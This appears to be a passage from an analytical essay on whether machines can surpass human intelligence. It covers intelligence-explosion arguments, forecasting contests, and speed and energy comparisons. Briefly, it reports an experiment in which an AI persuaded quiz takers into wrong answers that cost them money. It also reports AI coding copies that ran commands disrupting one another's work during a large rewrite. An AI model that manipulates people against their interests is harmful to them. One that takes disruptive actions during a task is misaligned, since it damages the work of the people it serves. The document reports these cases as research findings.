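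Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. The proof requires a method that works on every source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas Dr. Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour. One such source could label its examples using a cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A short program can produce the labels, but trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn. It has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit, such as the fact that chess players nearly always follow the rules.

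Guerzhoy added that, by the same proof, no machine could learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, although machines learned to do that years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He also noted, citing the No Free Lunch theorems, that a learning method can succeed if it suits the problem. He did not claim to have proved that human-like AI is tractable.

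This reply seems decisive against the proof, though someone might still repair it by describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. Van Rooij and Guest still hold their broader position. In a news release about a later paper, Radboud University reported their view that research based on AI models will never adequately replace understanding human thought.

Even a repaired theorem would not show that intelligence depends on biological material, because it would apply to any efficient process that learns behaviour from examples, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Brains would be an exception only if they got their abilities in another way, for example because evolution had supplied much of what they need. In that case, engineers might find another way too.

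### How material affects efficiency

Even if several materials can support the same ability, some may do so much more efficiently than others. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, builds a definition around this idea. He measures a system's intelligence as:

intelligence = goal-directed work ÷ information irreversibly processed

Work here includes the physical effects that a system's actions set off in its surroundings, to the extent that they serve its goal. A system processes information irreversibly when it destroys a distinction. For example, after a computer erases a memory, nobody can tell from the machine what was there. Physics sets a minimum on the resources this uses, and Fagan argues that the minimum depends on the physical quantity that carries the information. If the resource is energy released as heat, the minimum is proportional to the temperature, so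 a colder device can in principle release less.

Suppose two systems each do 600 units of useful work. System A irreversibly processes 100 units of information and system B processes 300, so A scores 6 units of work per unit of information and B scores 2. If processing each unit of information takes 5 units of energy in A's material and 1 in B's, A uses 500 units of energy and B uses 300. A is more intelligent by this measure, but B does the same work with less energy because of what it is made of.

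The formula applies equally to cells, chips and anything else, so it excludes no material from the start. It seems less suitable for ranking minds. A simple switch that starts a whole factory causes a huge amount of work while processing very little information, so it would apparently get an excellent score. Fagan's lower limits also don't show whether brains or chips use less energy today, because real devices use far more than the minimum.

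The fly experiments are a small example of how material can affect performance without removing an ability. Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated fly's muscles with other simulated devices, including electric motors with gears. The leg reflex still worked in 39 of 40 settings. Walking relied on an added controller, and its speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second depending on how quickly the devices responded.

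### What working AI systems show

Machines can hold conversations, prove new theorems and learn unfamiliar games, so these abilities, like any others that a machine has demonstrated, don't require living cells. We don't need the physical Church–Turing thesis to reach that conclusion. For abilities that no machine has shown yet, we still have to rely on arguments such as Chalmers's and on the poor record of people who, like Descartes, predicted that machines would never do some particular thing. Existing AI systems don't confirm that a computer could emulate a brain, because they don't work by copying one.

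Some of these abilities are affordable in the same systems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned new games for about $340 each. But we can infer little about the cost of one ability from the cost of another, and nothing about the cost of emulating a human brain. An objection based on cost can therefore hold for emulation even if it fails for language models.

We can't tell from performance alone whether a machine is conscious. Chalmers holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also share its consciousness and understanding. Even if he is right, this doesn't settle whether language models have either, because their structure is different. Cao notes that someone could accept that the same organisation brings the same experience and still deny that anything made of another material could be organised like a brain. Searle would deny that even a perfect computer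 simulation of a brain must have a mind.

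## Is there room above the human level?

Even if silicon can do everything that brain cells do, machines can surpass us only if intelligence can go much higher than the human level. People have already reached the limit at some tasks. A careful child never loses at noughts and crosses, and no superintelligence could do better. But that limit applies to one task, and we can't infer from it how well anyone could play chess or design a vaccine. Human intelligence as a whole would be near the limit only if people were close to the best possible performance at most of the things we use intelligence for.

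### What evolution settled for

A bigger or better brain spreads through a population only if it helps its owners reproduce more than it hinders them. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses roughly 20% of the body's energy at rest. A baby's skull also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. These limits help explain why our brains are not larger, but they don't apply to machines. A data centre, for example, can draw as much power as a town.

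Our ancestors also faced no selection pressure to perfect most of the abilities we now care about. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that nothing on the African savannah rewarded people for getting the best possible score in a forecasting contest. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that we may be close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since we started one soon (by evolutionary standards) after we became able to. Chalmers likewise thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

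People also differ a great deal in ability, although their brains have the same basic design and use about the same energy. The best mathematicians prove theorems that most of us couldn't prove in a lifetime. The AI Futures Project adds that the most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. It would be odd if the best person alive today were the best possible. This doesn't tell us how much room is left, though. There may be only a little, as in sprinting, where new records often beat the old ones by hundredths of a second.

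### Copying, editing and enlarging a mind

Software has several advantages over any brain. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes how a mind that runs on a computer could use them.

The owners of a human-level machine could give it more hardware. Sotala cites estimates that emulating a human brain in real time would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd put the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter at about 10⁴⁰. The laws of physics therefore seem to leave plenty of room above the human level, although nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's limit, and more operations don't automatically produce more intelligence.

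Engineers could also improve the software. Between 1988 and 2003, solving one production-planning problem on a computer became 43 million times faster. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A digital mind might make similar improvements to itself, or run thousands of slightly different copies and keep the ones that do best. It might also gain new senses. Sotala discusses Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive the structure of computer code as easily as we see that a ball is blue in any light.

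Copying may be the most important advantage. A person needs about two decades of upbringing and education before doing much skilled work, whereas a trained program can run on a second computer as soon as someone has copied the files. If one copy learns a skill, the others can receive it without practising. Copies could also cooperate better than people do. In a large group of people, each member is tempted to let the others do the work, but copies that cared only about a shared goal would not be. Sotala thought digital minds might even merge.

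AI companies already run many copies of the same model, and every copy has what the model learned in training. Editing a model is harder. Sotala warned that many of the advantages an AI could have depend on how easy it is to understand and modify, and today's neural networks contain billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Developers usually improve them by training them again. Identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so they may all make the same mistake.

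### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice.

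The guide compares them to ways of being a better baker, who might bake cakes faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

Only the third form clearly requires room above the human level in the sense used here. Chalmers stipulated that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. The philosopher Philip Larrey (2017), in *Would Super-Human Machine Intelligence Really Be Super-Human?*, objected that speeding up a process produces superhuman intelligence only if the process was intelligent to begin with. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others, so all three could indirectly accomplish the same things. For example, a very fast human-like mind could spend what felt like centuries trying to design a better one. But it would succeed only if a better mind is possible and a human-like mind can find the design, so the example doesn't prove that there is room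 for higher-quality intelligence.

Adding more minds helps most when they can divide the work. If 90% of a job can be split up and the other 10% has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks collective superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a 2025 talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have capabilities that no individual has. He also cited *kaizen*, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which factory workers who received carefully chosen information about the whole production process were better able to improve their own part of it.

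Weyl is right that groups can do what individuals can't. No single person could design and build a modern computer chip, for example. This is good evidence that individual humans are not at the limit of problem-solving ability, though a defender of human superiority can reply that the groups consist of humans. The disagreement over whether existing institutions are already superintelligent is about the definition of the word. They are not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, because a collective superintelligence has to outperform every current system by a wide margin.

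Weyl's examples also set a higher standard for machines, since a machine could surpass every individual and still be worse than a large company at what companies do. Sotala thought digital minds could eventually do better than organisations, because organisations become less efficient as they grow and small internal groups can divert them from their goals. An organisation can add people, but it can't make each person think faster or redesign their brains.

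### From human-level AI to something better

Room above us would not matter much if nobody could get there. Chalmers argued that human-level AI would soon lead to something more intelligent. His *extension argument* has three premises:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
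3. Extending the method will produce AI that is more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers pointed out, better sex does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

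Chalmers thought the other two premises followed from this definition, but the last one needs a little more support. He counted a system as human-level if it matched an average person. A slightly better system would still be worse than the best people, so developers would have to extend the method repeatedly, as they have done with language models for years. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess by playing against itself, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. These results are evidence against the concern that a model trained on human writing will stop improving once it writes as well as we do.

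The extension argument gets us only a little above the human level. The more famous argument for going much further comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. (Definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can.
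4. If humans designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a still better one, and so on.

Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good compared the machine with any one person, but no one person designs a modern AI system. A machine could be better at design than each of its thousand designers and still be worse than the thousand working together. Its owners could make up the difference by running a thousand copies of it, so the argument may depend on the machine being easy to copy as well as intelligent.

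The "and so on" step requires each machine to be enough of an improvement on the last to make a similar improvement itself. Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument. He called it the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Whether the gains from one machine to the next stay constant or shrink makes an enormous difference. Suppose human intelligence is 1 on some scale and the first machine reaches 1.10. The table compares a series of machines that are each 10% better than the last with a series whose gains halve every time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on).

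| Generation | Gains stay at 10% | Gains halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

Chalmers thought the thesis had some plausibility because small differences in design ability can have large effects. His example was Turing, who could design a computer where an average person would design nothing of importance. The example is weak because it starts with a famous success, and many very intelligent people have also designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also admitted that the argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, and the choice of measure was already a problem for comparing people with machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the question as one of returns on investment. He asks how much more intelligence a system gets by using its intelligence to improve itself.

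The history of science gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. A commenter on the *Superintelligence 5* guide compared four lists of major discoveries with the number of scientists, and found that discoveries per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. Another commenter, who experiments on graphene, replied that early researchers had made the easy discoveries. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, but each of his own was harder than the last. If making minds more intelligent is like this, later machines will have more intelligence but also harder problems to solve. However, these figures concern the effect of adding more scientists, and nobody has been able to test the effect of making scientists themselves ten times better.

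Chollet too used science as an example in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, because a brain can achieve little without a suitable body, an upbringing and a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. This is a good objection to the idea that a brilliant but isolated program could quickly become all-powerful. It is a weaker objection to machines surpassing us, because they can also use our books, laboratories and computers. Even people raised in the same civilisation differ in what they can do with it.

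Machines could surpass us without an intelligence explosion. Even in the last column of the table, every machine is better than we are. The proportionality thesis bears on whether machines can get *far* above the human level by improving themselves.

### Limits that apply to every mind

Some problems have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

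Some computing problems are similar. With one well-known method of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more cities in the same time. Nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But Sotala notes that many problems that are intractable in general have special cases that are easy for an algorithm designed for them. Finding such cases takes intelligence, so a more intelligent system might solve many practical problems that look hopeless to us.

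Dominitz and Manski give missing data as a "cautionary case study" for superintelligence. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Out of every 10,000 people approached, roughly 135 answered, and 73 of those supported Trump. Without further assumptions, we can conclude only that his support among all 10,000 was between about 0.7%, if none of the others supported him, and 99.4%, if all of them did.

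Polling ten times as many people would leave this range just as wide if the response rate stayed the same. To narrow it, pollsters need a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer. They usually assume that, after adjusting for things like age, these people resemble those who answered. Doctors have a similar problem. If a patient took drug A, nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient on drug B.

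Dominitz and Manski don't expect AI based on current machine learning to be better than people at finding believable assumptions, though they allow that some new kind of AI might be. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning research mostly relies on the same convenient assumption as the pollsters. Because this reflects researchers' habits, it is only weak evidence of what the machines could do. A very able machine might think of a cheap way to reach people who ignore pollsters, and so get the data it needed. With only the original poll, though, it would face the same limits as we do.

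These limits apply to any mind, so they give no reason to think that people are at the top. Machines would have little room to do better only if people were already close to the limits.

### How predictable is an election?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is little room above the human level in some important tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that machines are far better than people at games like chess, but attribute this to speed of calculation, which they think matters in few real-world tasks. They argue that in many other tasks, some of the error is *irreducible* because chance affects the outcome, and people already perform almost as well as anyone could. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly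 if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools.

Even a perfect forecaster has some irreducible error. Forecasters often measure error with the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.7² = 0.49 if the candidate loses, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A less skilled forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. Even an ideal mind could remove only 0.01 of that error, because the rest comes from chance.

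The AI Futures Project accepted that every field has some irreducible error, but saw no reason to put the limit exactly at the current human level. It wrote that someone arguing in 1980 that humans had already reached the limit in forecasting would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later identified *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records, and then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The group conceded that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement.

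In 2024, people still forecast better than language models on a set of questions called ForecastBench. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best language model 0.136 (lower is better), according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus has since run a series of contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

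| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer of 2026, ten professionals faced the ten best bots. The 0.26-point gap between the teams was tiny compared with how much the result varied from question to question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. Individually, four professionals still ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding weaker bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

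Other results are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, and a bot was in first place on 20 August. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the rankings are public.

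Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since the bots have not clearly outperformed a team of trained humans. But this is weak evidence for a ceiling at the human level. Bots on their way to surpassing us would also match us at some point, and these bots closed most of a 20-point gap in about a year. If they are still level with us after several more seasons, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger.

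Researchers could also test for a ceiling by combining the two teams' forecasts. If both teams were already at the limit, both would be giving the true probabilities, and combining them would improve nothing. Combined forecasts that were clearly better than either team's own would therefore show that there was room for improvement.

Even a small advantage in forecasting can be valuable. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets earns an average of four cents per dollar staked, which adds up over thousands of bets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and Alexander believed him. But founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it, so such stories are weaker evidence than a tournament that counts every entrant.

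### Persuading people to act against their interests

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The self-interest condition matters because it is much easier to change what people say than to get them to do something against their interests. They criticised how others had interpreted the study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, the AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

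A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer. People took a quiz in which correct answers could earn them money, while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could also earn money by succeeding. The quiz takers followed the AI's advice more often than the humans', even when the advice was wrong and reduced their earnings.

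This is evidence that AI can outdo ordinary people at persuasion, including persuasion against the listener's interests. It does not refute the prediction, which was about trained humans. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their interests, which makes their case different from persuading someone to give a stranger their savings. A fair test would need experienced salespeople or negotiators and larger stakes, which would be hard to arrange ethically.

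### People who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more general reason for doubting that machines will surpass us. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, since humans have always extended their abilities with tools. Modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but can do vastly more.

This comparison makes it almost impossible for a machine to win. A person with a chess program can play at least as well as the program by copying its moves, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the person can hardly do better than that. It would be strange to conclude that the program is no better at chess than the person. The comparison is useful, however, for judging whether people will still have something to contribute. If a person and an AI together forecast better than the AI alone, the person is adding something. If the person only slows the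 AI down, the AI has surpassed the human at that task, even if the human is formally in charge.

### What low ceilings would rule out

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections and persuasion, machines would still have plenty of room to surpass us in mathematics, engineering and medicine. But if people are also near the limit in many other tasks, even the best possible mind could exceed us only slightly in them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would then be very hard to meet, because it requires a machine to exceed us *greatly* in virtually all domains of interest.

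Russell's comparison by dominance avoids this problem because it allows ties. A machine would still have surpassed us if it tied with us at noughts and crosses and at forecasting elections, and beat us at everything else.

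## What comparisons of speed show

The argument for machine superiority requires machines to have advantages that would take them past the human level, and people mention speed most often. A transistor, the tiny switch in a chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second, while most neurons fire at most a few hundred times. Signals also travel much faster in machines. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* gives 120 metres per second as the limit for nerve fibres and 300 million metres per second for light signals between processors.

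| | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (times per second) | 200 | 2 billion | 10 million |
| Signal speed (metres per second) | 120 | 300 million | 2.5 million |

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom gave similar ratios in 2014, ten million and about two million. Many nerves are slower still, and The Conversation reports that pain fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 2 metres per second.

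Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that physics would allow a brain that computes a million times as fast as ours. Such a brain would do a year of thinking roughly every 31 seconds. Bostrom, quoted by Larrey, imagined an emulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a real one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in half a day. At a million times the speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

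Yudkowsky and Soares were more cautious in their 2025 book. They supposed that one neural spike does the work of 1,000 transistor operations, and compared a transistor's billion operations per second with a neuron's 100 spikes per second. The machine would still be 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 times as fast. Critics objected that a spike does far more work than 1,000 operations. That is probably true if we count every operation, but operations that run in parallel take no extra time. Speed depends on how many operations have to happen one after another, and on whether anyone has enough hardware to run the rest in parallel.

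### From switching to thinking

Suppose a single processor simulated a brain by updating one synapse per clock cycle. At 2 billion cycles per second, it would need about 14 hours to update 100 trillion synapses once. A brain's synapses all work at the same time, and each passes on a signal about once a second or less. The processor would therefore be about 50,000 times slower than the brain, even though its parts switch ten million times faster than the brain's.

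A neuron also does more than a transistor. A single neuron combines signals from about a thousand synapses, whereas multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 20,000 transistors.

AI chips do many calculations in parallel, but each step takes much longer than one tick of the clock. Ege Erdil worked through the delays in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from 2024:

1. One clock cycle takes about a nanosecond, a billionth of a second.
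2. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles.
3. The basic operation in a language model is multiplying two large tables of numbers. On the Nvidia chip that Erdil discussed, this takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently.
4. A large model does about 200 of these multiplications in a row to produce one *token*, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. That takes 20 milliseconds.

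One token therefore takes about 20 million clock cycles. A fast neuron could fire four times in the same 20 milliseconds. Chips that share a model also have to wait for one another. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, combining results across the chips in one machine takes at least 30 microseconds, even if the result is a single byte.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that people can recognise a picture in about half a second, while a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs. The brain must therefore manage with no more than about 100 steps in a row, while AI programs of the time needed millions. The brain can do so much in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once.

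Feldman's point also supports the claim that machines could think very fast. If recognising a picture takes only 100 steps, a machine with enough parallel parts and steps of one microsecond could do it in a tenth of a millisecond, 5,000 times as fast as a person. But this would take a lot of hardware. A commenter on Erdil's post calculated that giving each of the 175 billion connections in a model like GPT-3 its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as a leading chip had. The commenter thought engineers could build such a machine, but that slower, shared hardware would be more profitable.

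Engineers can also use fast signals to make a system bigger instead of faster. By AI Impacts' figures, if a signal has to cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most about 60 centimetres wide, while an electronic system with the same time limit could be as big as a dwarf planet.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Another way to compare speeds is to count all the operations a system does per second, including the parallel ones. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain's performance. One of his methods multiplies three numbers:

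- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each passes on between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second on average.
- Reproducing the effect of each spike takes between 1 and 100 basic calculations.

The lowest values give 10¹³ calculations per second and the highest give 10¹⁷. Much of this range comes from the last number, because nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry matters for thinking. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. *Artificial Stupidity* mentions two estimates, one of about 10¹⁴, based on what robots need to detect edges in images, and one of at most 10¹⁷, from Bostrom. The estimates Sotala cited for brain emulation start at 10¹⁸, because an emulation has to reproduce how the brain works and not just what it achieves.

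Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. It would have the computing power of 100 brains if the low end of Carlsmith's range is right, but it would take 100 H100s to match one brain if the high end is right.

We can't tell from computing power how fast a system finishes a particular task, either. An average typist produces about one token per second, but Erdil pointed out that a brain doing 10¹⁵ calculations per second would have enough capacity to run the language models of early 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

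### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures human speed by what people do, in bits per second. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist copies two words per second. At five letters per word, and about one bit per letter because English is predictable, that is 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One champion memorised a cube in 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 ÷ 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards at 17.7 bits per second. Scientific American gives the usual range as 5 to 20 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister's table also includes reading at 28 to 45 and recognising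 objects at 30 to 50, so ten bits per second is only a rough figure.

A whole person transmits about 10 bits per second, about the same as a single neuron in the cortex, while the light-sensitive cells used for colour vision in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Since the speed of a brain's parts is such a poor guide to how fast a person acts, we should be careful about inferring a machine's speed from its transistors.

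The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He said including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes 465 bits per second. It assumed 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. But the calculation overestimates the rate because it treats the joints as moving independently and unpredictably. Calculating a typist's rate from the number of keys, without allowing for the predictability of English, would overestimate it for the same reason.

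Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the figure as the rate at which people make high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, while practised movements and the sense of touch handle the details. Similarly, shared knowledge lets a few words convey a lot in conversation. Jiang leaves open whether people form plans internally at a faster rate. Zheng and Meister doubt that they do, and predict that Elon Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

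A more important limitation for comparing minds is that the measure counts the choices a person makes but not the thought behind them. A chess player who takes three minutes to choose among 30 legal moves produces about 0.03 bits per second, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion.

Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every human task because computing power keeps doubling. Speed alone doesn't support that conclusion, but they give a good example of how it can matter. In matches of the video game StarCraft, organisers made the AI players act no faster than people can, because the machines could otherwise have won just by taking more actions per second.

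### Timing the work

We can avoid many of these difficulties by timing people and machines at the same work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists these two 2026 models at 66 and 75 tokens per second. The table compares the faster model with people.

| Activity | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Average typist | 0.85 |
| Fast typist | 2 |
| Recommended speed for a spoken presentation | 2.7 |
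| Typical silent reading | about 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing | about 56 |

The model writes about 66 times as fast as the average person types and 14 times as fast as most people read. This is a big advantage, but far less than a millionfold one. Models also often write long reasoning before they answer, just as people stop to think. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 took at least 2.27 seconds to begin its answer, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

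The speed advantage can be smaller on longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI can operate ordinary computer programs. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. If GPT-6 Astra were a million times as fast as a person, that person would need about 76 years to do one of these tasks.

The gain was bigger in one large programming project. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines. Claude finished in 11 days, writing up to 1,300 lines per minute. Sumner thought a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which would make Claude about 33 times as fast.

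Most of this speed came from using many copies at once. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that the copies wrote 690 million tokens. At 70 tokens per second, a single copy would have needed 114 days to write them. At Anthropic's usual prices, the work would have cost about $165,000, including the far larger amount of text that the copies read. Some copies also ran commands that disrupted the others' unfinished work, until Sumner had the instructions changed.

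The project suited machines unusually well. Bun already existed, so Claude did not have to design it, and a test suite with a million checks showed whether the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, and his figure for the human team is an estimate. But even if the team could have finished in four months, Claude would have been about 11 times as fast.

### Energy per task

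Erdil notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 GPU on 700. These figures alone don't show that the brain is more efficient, because watts measure only how much energy a system uses per second. To compare the energy each uses per task, we also need to know how long each takes and how many tasks it does at once.

An average typist needs about ten minutes to copy a 500-word page, and the typist's brain uses about 12,000 joules in that time. Suppose a language model writes 50 words per second on eight H100s. It finishes a page in ten seconds, and the chips use 56,000 joules. If the same chips write 50 pages at once for different users, each page takes only about 1,100 joules. The brain uses about a fifth as much energy per page as the chips in the first case and about ten times as much in the second.

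Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a typical request would take a person ten minutes, the machine uses less energy on it than the person's brain would. Harder problems can take a model hundreds of times as many tokens, so this comparison doesn't show that machines use less energy for every kind of thinking. Google's figure also leaves out the energy used to train the model, but the brain's figure leaves out the energy it used during the person's years of education.

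### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years. It probably wouldn't, because thinking faster wouldn't help a dog understand something beyond its abilities, such as what a proof is. A faster mind is therefore not always a better one, which is why Chalmers did not count speed alone as greater intelligence.

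Extra time helps a mind whose methods would eventually find the answer, but it wouldn't help a dog play better chess. A commenter on Erdil's post gave the example of chess programs in 1997. On an ordinary computer, they were weaker than the best human players at normal speeds but could match them with much more time per move. On faster hardware, the same programs would have played better moves in the same time.

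A large increase in speed can bring only a small improvement. If a chess program examined every possible line of play, with 30 legal moves at each turn, running it a million times as fast would let it search only about four turns further ahead. Better judgement about which lines to ignore could improve its play more.

A human-like mind would gain more from speed than Vinge's dog because people can write down what they learn, correct their mistakes and invent new methods. A mathematician with a thousand years to work would have a good chance of solving a problem that nobody can solve in a lifetime. Vinge's example refutes the claim that speed always improves the quality of thought, but it is weak evidence about minds that already do mathematics.

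### When thinking is not the slow part

Even an infinitely fast thinker may have to wait for an experiment to finish. *Amdahl's law*, which limits how much extra workers can speed up a job, also limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the project's original time spent on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before.

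Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of laboratory work. Even if the thinking took no time, the laboratory work would still take 10 days, so faster thinking can make the project at most ten times as fast. If thinking made up only half of the project's time, the project could become at most twice as fast.

| Thinking becomes faster by a factor of | Overall speed-up if 90% is thinking | Overall speed-up if 50% is thinking |
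|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

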